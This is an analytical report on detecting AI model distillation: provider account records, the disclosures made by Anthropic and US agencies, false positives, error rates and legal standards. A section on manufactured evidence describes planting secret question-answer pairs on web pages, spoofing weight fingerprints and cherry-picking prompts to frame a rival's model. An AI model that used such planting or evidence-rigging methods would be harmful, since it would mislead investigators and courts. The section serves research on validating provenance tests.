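Marking only suspicious requests largely avoids this problem, because little marked text would reach the web. The provider could also use a separate key for each suspected account, so that a match would identify which account's answers the student learned from. If it tested 10,000 keys, it would need a p-value below five in a million to keep the overall chance of a false alarm under 5%. The account's owner could still have sold or published the answers, so the provider would also need evidence of who was behind the account.

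## Usage records held by the teacher's provider

The tests described so far examine the student for signs of a teacher. The teacher's provider can also check its own records of who sent which prompts and what answers they received. These records are usually the best evidence that someone collected the teacher's outputs, but they contain much less about what the collector did with them, because that happened on someone else's computers.

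### What a provider records

A provider normally records the time, account, IP address, model version and number of tokens for each request, since it needs most of these for billing. It may also record metadata, such as the name of the program that sent the request. The account includes registration details and a payment method. Many providers also keep prompts and answers for a limited time to investigate abuse.

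Some business customers have "zero data retention" agreements, under which the provider doesn't keep the text. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions a platform for biology researchers that hid the content of its requests by sending them through such a service. The provider can then measure the volume of traffic but can't tell what anyone asked. Customers can also reach a model through a cloud company or another intermediary, which holds some of the records.

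### Linking accounts to one operator

A single account may look ordinary. Anthropic attributes almost 300,000 requests over ten days to a network of 5,380 accounts used by Moonshot, an average of fewer than six requests per account per day, which is about what one person might send. At the peak of the campaign it attributes to Alibaba, however, about 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests in a day. That is roughly 850 per account, or one every 100 seconds around the clock, which no person would send by hand.

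To find a campaign like Moonshot's, the provider has to look for features that accounts share.

| Clue | What suggests a single operator | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Many accounts use the same card | An employer or reseller pays for many people |
| Network | Accounts connect from the same addresses | A university, a privacy service or a reseller |
| Timing | Accounts start, stop and take over from each other together | Shared working hours, or software that runs on a schedule |
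| Prompts | Accounts send variations of one long template | A published template or a popular application |

Anthropic found several of these clues in the traffic it attributed to DeepSeek in February. Accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. Anthropic also approximates a typical prompt, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning. Anyone might send such a prompt once, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts are hard to explain as the work of separate customers.

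A shared payment card and a shared network address can be weaker evidence together than they seem, because both may have the same cause. Suppose one in 1,000 pairs of unrelated accounts shares a card and one in 50 shares an address. If the two were independent, only one pair in 50,000 would share both. But a reseller may register all its accounts with the same few cards and send all their traffic through the same addresses, so a student's account and a laboratory's would match on both. Payment and network data would then identify the reseller, and only the prompts could be used to tell its customers apart.

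To count the requests a laboratory sent through a reseller, the provider has to separate them from other customers' requests. One network that Anthropic described in February ran over 20,000 accounts and mixed distillation requests with unrelated ones. Suppose a reseller's accounts sent 10 million requests, and 300 of a random sample of 1,000 match the laboratory's template. The laboratory probably sent about 3 million, with a 95% range of 2.7 to 3.3 million. Attributing all 10 million to the laboratory would more than triple its total.

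Attributing a group of accounts to a company takes further evidence. Anthropic reports that request metadata led it to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it relied on metadata and infrastructure, then compared the timing with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, nearly half the traffic moved to it within 24 hours. This shows that the operator wanted the latest Claude, but many ordinary customers do too, so the switch is weaker evidence of the operator's identity than the names of individual staff would be.

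### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic's announcement of 23 February 2026 attributed over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three laboratories. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. The announcement says the laboratories' purpose was to improve their own models, but it doesn't name any model trained on the answers. Anthropic inferred the purpose mainly from the content and volume of the requests.

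Its September report covers seven laboratories, including the original three.

| Laboratory | Exchanges attributed | Period in 2026 | What Anthropic reports about training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Answers helped train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | Saved answers for training; no version named |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Saved answers for training; no version named |
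| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Cleaned data for its GLM models; probably used Claude's output throughout its training process |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Prepared data for future models |
| SenseTime | No figure | No period | Included purchased transcripts in its distillation data |
| MiniMax | No figure | No period | Ran a reselling service, apparently to collect training data |

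The totals depend on how Anthropic assigned accounts. In a letter to a US Senate committee dated 10 June, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026). If both figures are right and cover the same accounts, Alibaba must have sent at least 122 million more in the eight weeks to the end of July, or about 2.2 million a day, which is not far below the reported peak. It seems at least as likely that Anthropic later linked more accounts to Alibaba. Some accounts in one of Alibaba's two main pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it divided that traffic.

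Not every exchange became a training example either. Most of the requests attributed to Zhipu were to clean up answers it had already collected, and others were to grade the output of its own or another company's model. Even so, if Alibaba's 151 million exchanges were as long as Lambert assumed when he estimated the size of the February campaigns, they would contain 1.4 to 3.7 trillion tokens, far more than any fine-tuning set mentioned so far.

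The claim about Alibaba is the most specific, because it names the student models. Anthropic reports that Alibaba saved Claude's answers and converted them into data for supervised fine-tuning, but it doesn't publish the evidence that this data was used to train particular Qwen models. Alibaba released the first Qwen 3.5 models in February 2026, so they can't have been trained on exchanges from May to July. Anthropic must be referring either to answers that Alibaba collected earlier or to later models in the same series.

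A provider can sometimes learn about a customer's training from its own records, if the customer used the teacher for engineering work. According to Anthropic, SenseTime had Claude write its distillation pipeline and launch and monitor training runs, and Alibaba and Zhipu also used Claude to work on their training systems. Such requests could include the names of the datasets and the model being trained, which would be almost as good as the developer's own records. However, Anthropic hasn't published any of these requests or named the SenseTime model.

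The most unusual allegation is that Moonshot forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's. The 300,000 requests mentioned above were among those forwarded. Anthropic makes a similar claim about DeepSeek, involving customers who used other companies' coding tools. Serving another model's answers isn't distillation, but Anthropic also says Moonshot saved at least some of the answers and prepared them for training.

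This allegation would be easy to check while the forwarding continued. An outside examiner could send Kimi 20 requests, each containing a different random 12-digit number, and ask Anthropic to search its records for those numbers. If even one appeared in the records within seconds of being sent, that would almost rule out coincidence. Anthropic doesn't report such a test. It relies instead on customers' requests that reached Claude, including one from an engineer at a Chinese state-owned company who believed they were using Kimi.

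Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic published domain names and an IP address that others could use to investigate a fraudulent dating-app network described in the same report, but nothing comparable for the seven laboratories. It has good reasons not to release the records in full, since they contain other people's passwords and business secrets, but an independent examiner could inspect them privately. This would be particularly useful because Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and used its February announcement to argue for restricting chip exports to China.

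### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google have disclosed less. In a February 2026 memo to a US House committee, OpenAI described accounts associated with DeepSeek employees that accessed its models through intermediaries. The memo is evidence of access, but it does not establish which DeepSeek models, if any, were trained on the answers. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) presents OpenAI's and Anthropic's accusations together and lists DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, but does not specify what each company alleged about each laboratory.

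Google's threat report of the same month described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini but did not name a company behind it. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) nonetheless counts Google among the companies that accused Chinese firms in February. Without a named operator, investigators have no student model to test, so Google's account establishes at most that someone tried to collect Gemini's answers.

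The three companies have since begun working together against distillation, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Combining their records could reveal an operator who spreads requests across several providers. But if they share records, two companies that name the same laboratory may be relying on the same evidence.

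### The US government advisory

The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made their own accusations on 8 September 2026 in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, which is Zhipu's name outside China. Anthropic's list of seven laboratories leaves out StepFun but includes Xiaomi and SenseTime, which the advisory doesn't name.

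The agencies name student models more freely than Anthropic does. They link DeepSeek's R1 and V3 to twelve American models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude Fable 5, and its earlier Kimi K2 to GPT-4o. They also link MiniMax's M2 to Claude and Gemini models, and StepFun's Step 4 to Claude and GPT models. According to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026), the agencies also accuse Z.AI of taking billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026.

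For DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun, the agencies provide no account records or prompts, and they don't explain how they know that a teacher's answers were used to train a particular model. Their only footnote in these entries cites DeepSeek's technical report for the cost of training V3. The agencies may well have intelligence that they can't publish, but without it readers can only check the claims against known facts, and some of the dates conflict with those facts.

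According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled the twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. It later updated R1 once, in May 2025 (R1-0528), and V3 several times. For some of the American models, the table shows the first version of R1 and of V3 that came out afterward.

| American model | Released | First R1 afterward | First V3 afterward |
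|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Original R1 | Original V3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | R1-0528 | V3-0324, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | R1-0528 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1-0528, six days later | V3.1 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | None | V3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | Early August 2025 | None | V3.1, about two weeks later |
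| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | None | V3.2, December 2025 |

If "V3" includes V3.2, that would explain part of the list, because DeepSeek could have trained V3.2 on answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. An experimental V3.2 came out on the same day as Sonnet 4.5, so only the December release could realistically have been trained on both. No version of R1 came out late enough to have learned from either model.

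DeepSeek also could not have collected answers from GPT-5 or Sonnet 4.5 in the stated period, because neither was available to customers by mid-2025. The agencies probably combined several campaigns, some from late 2025, into one entry and gave the wrong end date. The list therefore can't support a claim about any particular pair of teacher and student, though DeepSeek may still have distilled other models.

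The other entries have similar problems. The agencies list Gemini 3 Pro among the sources for MiniMax's M2, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025 and Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November, so only a later update of M2 could have been trained on its outputs. Moonshot's entry lists "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana" as separate sources, although the second is a nickname for the first. It also includes GPT-OSS-20B, whose weights OpenAI has published. Anyone can run that model without an OpenAI account, so distilling it wouldn't appear in OpenAI's records and normally wouldn't breach any terms of service.

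### Replies and criticism

Chinese officials have rejected the accusations without addressing particular accounts or models. A foreign ministry spokesperson called them groundless in April, after a White House memo on distillation. After the September advisory, another urged the United States to stop making unfounded accusations and credited China's progress to technological self-reliance, as ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to questions about the advisory.

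Moonshot had replied in more detail in July, when Kimi K3 became the centre of the dispute. On 21 July Huang Zhenxin, the head of its enterprise business, denied that K3 was a distilled copy of existing models and credited its performance to new architecture, 李 reported in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (2026). The next day the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5. Chow reported in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026) that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's answers had gone into K3.

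In *正听* (2026), the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily (科技日报) also cited K3's original design as evidence against distillation. But an original design doesn't rule out fine-tuning on Claude's answers. The argument is stronger as a reply to the claim that K3's ability comes from Claude. 李 notes that even Dean Ball, an OpenAI strategist who attacked K3's release, accepted that distillation couldn't account for the model's performance.

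Shen reports a different argument from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, based on the release dates. Fable 5 became public on 1 July and K3 came out on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to train a new frontier model in about two weeks. That is far too short to train a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from scratch, but it could be enough for brief fine-tuning at the end. The interval may also have been longer, since Uren describes Anthropic as restoring access to Fable after the US government lifted export controls on 30 June, which implies that some customers had used it before.

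Anthropic's September report gives the Fable claim little support. It describes the campaigns Anthropic detected as aimed at Claude Opus models and mentions Fable in only one distillation case, which concerns Zhipu. The agencies may have had other evidence, such as records from intermediaries. Moonshot has published K3's weights, so Anthropic could also compare K3's loss on answers Anthropic sent with K3's loss on answers it did not send. The September report includes no such test for any of the seven laboratories.

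Other criticism concerns Anthropic's standing to complain. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic was widely mocked after the February announcement because it had recently agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books. Anthropic had not announced a lawsuit against the three laboratories at that point. Tian Feng, the Chinese expert quoted by Chen and Zhang, called the accusations an attempt to hold back Chinese competitors, who he said used lawful data. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused less than three months later. An investigator cannot determine whether the account records are accurate from Anthropic's conduct or Tian's former employer.

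### Resold transcripts and shared accounts

A laboratory can also obtain a teacher's answers without sending any prompts. Uren describes a market in which resellers give people in China access to American models, often for 70 to 90% less than the official price. The resellers' customers include students, professors, programmers and hobbyists as well as laboratories. Some resellers cover part of the discount by saving customers' prompts and the models' answers and selling them to companies that train models.

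Anthropic reports that SenseTime bought transcripts of this kind from data vendors. The provider's records would contain every exchange, but under the accounts of the original users or their reseller, so a search for SenseTime's staff, payment cards or addresses would find nothing. The prompts wouldn't help either, because they would be ordinary questions from thousands of people, without the repeated template that reveals a campaign.

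MiniMax allegedly went further and set up its own reseller through a shell company. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which Anthropic takes as a sign that MiniMax wanted the transcripts for training. That is plausible, but a reseller might also offer only American models because they are profitable to resell and customers in China have less need of a reseller to reach Chinese ones. Evidence that MiniMax saved the transcripts and added them to its training data would be much more persuasive.

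Purchased transcripts can also mislead the laboratory that buys them. Uren notes that some resellers charge for a leading American model but send requests to a cheaper one. A developer could therefore pay for Claude's answers and receive Qwen's. Tests on the student would then correctly point to Qwen, even though the developer's purchase records accurately showed an order for Claude.

If a provider still has the text of its answers, it can test whether the student was trained on those answers. Suppose the randomised comparison described earlier shows that the student was trained on answers sent to 200 apparently unrelated accounts. If all 200 belonged to one reseller, the student's developer probably obtained the answers from that reseller or a later buyer. The provider's records end at the reseller's account, so an investigator would need the seller's or buyer's records to establish who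 bought the transcripts, when, and what they were told about the source.

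## False positives and innocent explanations

Some developers train on a rival's answers without knowing it, because the answers were in a web crawl or a public dataset, or came through another company's model. A test that identifies the rival as the teacher has then detected a real influence, but accusing the developer would still be wrong. A test can also identify a teacher whose text never reached the student.

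### How a teacher's text spreads

*Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) maps how published models depend on one another. Its software reads the reports, dataset descriptions and code released with a model, lists every model and dataset mentioned as an ingredient, and then does the same for each of those. The mapping started from four unusually well-documented releases: Olmo 3, DR Tulu, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super and Hugging Face's SmolLM3. The map contains 2,526 models and datasets, connected by 9,112 links in chains of up to eight steps.

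Of these links, 1,654 lead back from the four releases and passed a check against the sources. For each release, between 75 and 82% of the links lead outside the developer's organisation. That share includes human-written datasets and tests used only for evaluation, so it doesn't measure how much text came from rivals' models. But 350 of the checked links concern operations such as generating, filtering or rewriting training data, and only 28 concern weights, so comparing weights would miss nearly all of this influence.

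DR Tulu, from the Allen Institute for AI, shows how a teacher model can go unnoticed. The main text of its paper names OpenAI's models as the source of its training data, but an appendix mentions further examples from ScholarQA, another of the institute's tools, whose code uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet by default. This doesn't prove that Claude wrote those examples, but someone who built on DR Tulu after reading the main text would have had no reason to expect any trace of Claude. Adhikesaven and colleagues report that some of the links they found were unknown even to the models' own developers. They could count only what developers disclose, so the real number of links is probably higher.

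Public datasets overlap in the same hidden way. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) traced 83 popular fine-tuning datasets back to their sources and found 430 datasets joined by 971 links. One of the 83, Caco-1.3M, inherited 38% of the problems in the mathematics benchmark Omni-Math from other datasets, although its makers never added the benchmark itself. A teacher model's answers can spread the same way, so two developers who chose different datasets may have trained on the same answers.

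Two models trained on the same teacher's outputs will also tend to resemble each other. Adhikesaven and colleagues counted which models developers most often used to generate, filter, rewrite or judge data, and found 70 uses of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the most common, and 43 of DeepSeek-R1, the second. Caution about licences can add to this concentration. From one Nvidia dataset, Olmo 3's developers kept only the reasoning examples written by DeepSeek and Qwen models, and excluded any that Llama had helped produce. If the maker of one R1 student accuses the maker of another and leaves R1 off the list of candidate teachers, a test may well wrongly identify the accuser's model as the teacher.

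A model can be traced to a teacher its developer never used, because the developer built on a published model that had been distilled from that teacher. Jang and colleagues' twelve later-generation models all started from students that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers and then released. The developers of ten of them added only reinforcement learning or self-play, with no new answers from R1. SCOUT identified R1 as the teacher of all twelve, which is correct if the claim is only that they descend from it. But if R1 had been a closed model, and another company had distilled it against the rules and released the students, the same result would have pointed to the developers of those ten models, who had never collected an answer from R1.

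Finally, models can become similar without any shared text. Strong models tend to make the same mistakes, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can lead different developers' models to work through problems and check their work in similar ways.

### What hides a real link

A test that compares the top candidate only with the runner-up can miss distillation from more than one teacher. Suppose a developer trains a model on answers from teachers A and B, and the comparison with an earlier version gives A a score of 0.30, B 0.28 and every other candidate 0.10. A's margin over B is only 0.02, so an investigator who required a margin of 0.067, the best threshold in Rawat and colleagues' controlled experiments, would report no distillation. The investigator would have to compare each candidate's score with those of all the others instead. Jang and colleagues did this for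 Dream-7B, whose developers had used answers from both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that it had moved toward both.

Paraphrasing the training data weakens the trace, but an investigator who knows about it can partly compensate. When Chen and Du replaced their distilled comparison models with ones trained on paraphrased reasoning, they could again clearly distinguish the paraphrase-trained suspects from the clean models. In practice, the investigator would have to guess that the developer had paraphrased the data, and roughly how.

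Later training creates a different problem, because the investigator may pick a reference model that already contains the teacher's influence. Jang and colleagues applied the reference-based method to their twelve R1 descendants. Using mathematical prompts, the method identified R1 as the teacher of all twelve when the reference was the model from before distillation, but of only three when the reference was the already distilled model. The choice of prompts mattered just as much. Even with the right reference, the method identified R1 for none of the twelve on one set of conversational prompts and for four on another.

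An online service's settings can also obscure a match. One such setting is temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are. In *DistDNA*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that lowering it from 1.0 to 0.8 shifted a model's fingerprint by 3.0 on one scale, more than the average distance of 2.7 between two models of the same family. An outsider who compares a teacher and a suspect at different temperatures could easily mistake the effect of the setting for a difference between the models, or occasionally for a resemblance.

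A developer can also disguise a teacher's influence on purpose, which makes a negative result weaker still.

### What a p-value of 10⁻²⁶ measures

Rawat and colleagues' detection test gave p-values below 10⁻²⁶ for all six students of GPT-OSS-120B. The calculation doesn't involve the probability that a student is innocent, so these p-values don't mean that the chance of innocence is one in 10²⁶.

The null hypothesis is that the margin between the top two candidates, over all prompts of the same kind, is no higher than the threshold. Suppose the margin averages 0.30 over 200 prompts, the threshold is 0.07, and the margins on single prompts have a standard deviation of 0.26. The test statistic is

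t = (0.30 − 0.07) / (0.26 / √200) = 12.5

The p-value is about 10⁻²⁶ after correcting for picking the best of four candidates. With the same margin but only 50 prompts, it would have been about 10⁻⁷. The student's training history is the same in both cases, and using more prompts only makes the measurement of the resemblance more precise.

Such a p-value rules out a lucky choice of prompts and a true margin too small to count, but not common ancestry. A student of the teacher's student, or of an unlisted model with similar outputs, could have a large, stable margin. All five false calls in the earlier experiments passed this significance test on both prompt sets.

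Chen and Du's p-values come from comparing the suspect with other models, which is the comparison that matters to someone accused. With 50 clean models, these p-values can't fall below 0.02. That looks far less impressive than 10⁻²⁶, but an investigator would have to train about 10²⁶ clean models to reach that figure this way.

### Error rates and starting probabilities

The useful figures are how often the method detects a true teacher and how often it names a wrong one. When other students of the same teacher had helped to set the threshold, Rawat and colleagues had no false calls in 19 students. The highest false positive rate r that is still consistent with this at 95% confidence satisfies

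(1 − r)¹⁹ = 0.05

which gives r = 14.6%. Even this is optimistic, because the formula treats the 19 students as independent, and they came from only four base models and three teachers.

For teachers that weren't used to set the threshold, the method detected 13 of 19 students and made five false calls, which gives a likelihood ratio of (13/19)/(5/19) = 2.6. If an investigator thought beforehand that distillation was 20% likely, a positive result raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.65, or a probability of 39%. A starting probability of 50% rises to 72%.

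Jang and colleagues ran the same method on two groups of 19 small students, one trained on mathematics and one on conversation, and got worse results. The table repeats the calculation for each case. Its last two columns illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates for any actual dispute.

| Test | Threshold set using the same teacher's other students? | Detected | False calls | Likelihood ratio | From 20% | From 50% |
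|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, mathematics | Yes | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 (taken as 15%) | 4.7 | 54% | 82% |
| Original, mathematics | No | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 | 2.6 | 39% | 72% |
| Repeat, mathematics | Yes | 11 of 19 | 3 of 19 | 3.7 | 48% | 79% |
| Repeat, mathematics | No | 11 of 19 | 10 of 19 | 1.1 | 22% | 52% |
| Repeat, conversation | Yes | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 | 2.6 | 39% | 72% |
| Repeat, conversation | No | 13 of 19 | 12 of 19 | 1.1 | 21% | 52% |

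In the repeat, a positive result for an unfamiliar teacher gave almost no evidence of distillation. This finding needs some caution because Jang and colleagues were comparing the method with their own. The two ratios of 1.1 are also rough, because they give detection counts only for thresholds set with the same teacher's other students. The counts are small too. Five false positives in 19 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 9 to 51%, and that uncertainty alone would put the ratio of 2.6 between 1.3 and 7.5.

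Nor do the ratios apply to a suspect that may have had no teacher at all, since every student in these tests had one.

A provider that screens 20 models distilled from other teachers, at a false positive rate of 5 in 19, should expect about five false accusations. An investigator who found a suspect through such a screening should start from a low probability that it was distilled from the provider's model. One who already has account records can reasonably start from a higher probability, but can't then count those records again as separate confirmation.

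### Combining several tests

Several positive tests can be more convincing than one, but an investigator can multiply their likelihood ratios only if the results are independent both among distilled models and among innocent ones. Results from tests on the same model usually aren't independent.

Suppose a style test and a loss comparison each flag 80% of distilled models and 20% of innocent ones, giving each a likelihood ratio of 4. If the tests were independent, both would flag 64% of distilled models and 4% of innocent ones, for a combined ratio of 16. A positive result on both would then raise the probability of distillation from 20% to 80%.

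Now suppose that 15% of innocent models have absorbed the teacher's text from the web, and that both tests always flag these models. To keep each test's overall rate at 20%, each must flag about 6% of the remaining innocent models. If the tests are independent among the remaining models, both flag 15.3% of all innocent models. The combined ratio falls to 0.64/0.153 = 4.2, and the probability to 51%. The second test adds almost no evidence because the two tests flag mostly the same innocent models.

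The same problem affects most evidence from a student's behaviour. A public dataset of Claude's answers could give a model Claude's phrasing, lower its loss on Claude's text and lead it to introduce itself as Claude, so three positive tests could have a single cause. Rawat and colleagues required the same candidate to win on two prompt sets. This guards against the peculiarities of one set of questions, but not against an innocent source that affects both.

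Two pieces of evidence support each other more when they have different innocent explanations. Training on web pages that contain Claude's outputs can make a model sound like Claude, but it wouldn't explain why thousands of accounts sent Claude variations of one prompt. A company that wanted only to evaluate Claude might create such accounts, but evaluation alone wouldn't make the company's own model assign unusually high probability to the exact answers the accounts received. An innocent developer would need a separate explanation for each finding. Account records and a randomised comparison of sent and unsent answers therefore support each other far better than two tests of style, which could share one innocent explanation.

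The safest way to combine tests is to run them all on the same control models and count how many innocent ones fail every test. That count reflects any dependence between the tests, so the investigator doesn't have to estimate it.

### Manufactured evidence

An accuser may also be dishonest. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies this case by attacking six methods for showing that one image classifier was stolen from another. Most of these methods use a set of unusual images that the owner's model misclassifies in particular ways. If the suspect model gives the same wrong answers often enough, the judge concludes that it was copied.

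A dishonest accuser can prepare images that mislead almost any model. It alters the pixels slightly until its own model and several others it has trained all make the desired mistake. Such mistakes often carry over to models the accuser has never seen. It then registers the images with a dated record and waits for a competitor to release a model.

This worked against all six methods when the judge set the threshold halfway between the results for copied and independent models. One target, Amazon's commercial image-recognition service Rekognition, gave the prepared answer to about 68% of the images, while the thresholds for the five methods that count matching answers were between 3% and 56%. Preparing the images took less than 20 minutes, not counting the time to train the accuser's own models. The dated record gave no protection because the accuser had prepared the evidence before the competitor's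 model existed.

An attacker can deliberately cause a false positive. *SELF* (2025), which proposes a weight fingerprint as an alternative to HuRef, describes an attack on HuRef in which the attacker searched for input tokens that made the fingerprint of Qwen1.5-7B closely resemble that of Llama2-7B, without changing either model. *RAFP* (2025) considers an accuser who plants a secret question and answer on web pages, waits for a developer to train on them, and then claims the resulting model. *FIT-Print* (2025) reports that false claims also succeeded against three other tests of model ownership.

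These studies concern model ownership, but an accuser who controls the prompts has a similar opportunity in a distillation test. It could try 10,000 prompts, keep the 200 on which the suspect most resembles its own model, and report a tiny p-value. The remedies that Liu and colleagues discuss would help. A neutral examiner can choose the prompts, or run the accuser's prompts on independently trained models and reject them if those models also test positive. The second check works only if the accuser committed to the prompts, with a dated record, before the suspect's release. Otherwise the accuser can tailor the prompts so that only the suspect tests positive.

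### Validating a test

A convincing validation needs control models for each innocent explanation that the accused developer might offer.

| Innocent explanation | Suitable control models |
|---|---|
| The teacher's text was on the web | Models trained on web pages from the same period, without deliberate distillation |
| A public dataset contained it | Models fine-tuned on the datasets the developer says it used |
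| Both models had the same teacher | Students of that teacher and of other teachers missing from the candidate list |
| The developer built on a distilled model | Other models built on the same intermediary |
| Similar methods gave similar habits | Models trained by reinforcement learning on their own attempts |

The choice of controls can decide the result, as Nikolić and colleagues found when they picked four at random. The investigator also has to know the controls' history. *TokenPrint* (2026), a study of another fingerprint for tracing models' ancestry, accepted only pairs with a documented relationship and kept its control models out of the calibration data. It also grouped DeepSeek's R1 students separately, because they descend from Qwen and Llama but had a different teacher. Documentation is often incomplete, so a model that nobody has described as distilled may still have been. A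 model whose training ended before the teacher's release is a safer control, although its age will make it different in other ways. The investigator can also fine-tune such a model on human-written answers, so that at least one group of controls was trained similarly to the suspect but without a teacher.

Before anyone tests the suspect model, the investigator should fix the prompts, candidate teachers, reference model, sampling settings and threshold, and deposit them with a third-party examiner. The examiner then gives her access to the suspect, the controls and some known students under code numbers, and she returns a verdict on each before learning which is which. This prevents her from treating an ambiguous result as a match because the model belongs to the company under suspicion. Unless the test concerns names, the examiner should also remove any names the models give themselves, since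 these could identify them.

To show with 95% confidence that a test's false positive rate is below 5%, an investigator needs 59 independent controls and no false positives among them. To show that the rate is below 1%, she needs 299. Fifty fine-tuned copies of one base model don't count as 50 independent controls if the suspect could come from any model family. If she changes the threshold after seeing the results, she needs a new set of models to find out how often the new threshold is wrong.

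## What a claimant has to prove in court

A provider that believes its model was distilled has to sue over a wrong the law already recognises, usually trade secret theft, copyright infringement or breach of contract. It then has to prove every element of that claim. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that AI companies are turning to trade secret suits partly because other intellectual property law gives their technology little protection.

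The claimant in a US civil case usually has to prove each element of the claim by a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that it is more likely true than not. An investigator who put the probability of distillation at 20% before running a test needs a result with a likelihood ratio above 4 to pass 50%, or above 9 if she started at 10%. Courts generally apply the standard to each element separately. Suppose a claim requires proof that the defendant collected the model's outputs and trained on them, and the evidence makes each 70% likely, independently of the other. The claimant has met the standard on both elements, although the probability that both are true is 49%.

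A claimant has to show less in the early stages of a case than at trial. A complaint survives a motion to dismiss if the facts it alleges, taken as true, make the claim plausible. For a preliminary injunction, the claimant normally has to show that it is likely to win. Many of the best-known rulings on copied technology come from these stages, so they don't establish how much proof would be enough at trial.

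| Claim | What the claimant has to prove | What this requires in a distillation case |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secret, by acquisition | A secret, reasonable protection, acquisition by improper means | Who collected the answers, and how |
| Trade secret, by use | A secret, reasonable protection, use without consent, knowledge of the improper source | Collection, and training on the answers |
| Copyright | Ownership of original expression, copying in fact, substantial similarity | That the defendant copied this teacher's text |
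| Contract | An agreement, a breach, usually a loss | Who collected the answers; training only if the broken term concerns it |

A claimant can usually establish liability for a trade secret or copyright violation without proving that the student model improved. But improvement affects how much money a court awards, and in a contract case it may be the only evidence of loss.

### What the secret would be

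The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information that is valuable because it isn't generally known or readily ascertainable, if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. In *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, Tishler (2026) thinks that a closed model's weights and training methods easily qualify for this protection. It is much less certain whether the model's answers can qualify, and in May 2026 she knew of no published decision that directly addressed the question.

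Copying is simpler to prove when the weights themselves were copied. In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled under unfair competition law for Douyin, which runs the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, against a competitor that had copied a model for turning users' pictures into comics. The court relied on a direct comparison of the two models' structure and parameters. Comparing weights would not reveal distillation.

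In a distillation case, the provider has to identify some other secret. Individual answers are poor candidates, because the provider sells them to anyone and customers publish many of them. Hidden reasoning traces are better candidates, though it is hard to call a trace secret if any customer can get it by asking.

Tishler quotes a more ambitious theory, in which the secret is everything the model has learned, which the owner offers only through controlled access. It would be hard to prove that a defendant took this secret, because the student doesn't contain the teacher's weights. It shares the teacher's behaviour, which every customer can observe.

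### Scraping and improper means

The closest precedent is a dispute over life insurance quotes. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Diaz, Colomar Garcia and colleagues, 2024), a request for US Supreme Court review written by lawyers for one of the defendants, reproduces the main opinions. Compulife sells software that calculates quotes from an encrypted database of rates, and anyone can get single quotes free on its website. Some competitors sent the site more than 800,000 automated requests in four days. The trial court found that they had collected between 3 million and 43.5 million quotes, which they used on their own websites.

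In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, held that a large collection of quotes could be a trade secret even if no single quote was. It also held that it might count as improper means to use a robot to collect more quotes than any human practicably could, and compared this to photographing a half-built factory from the air. After a second trial, the court in 2024 upheld a judgment that awarded Compulife about $184,000 in compensation and twice that in punitive damages.

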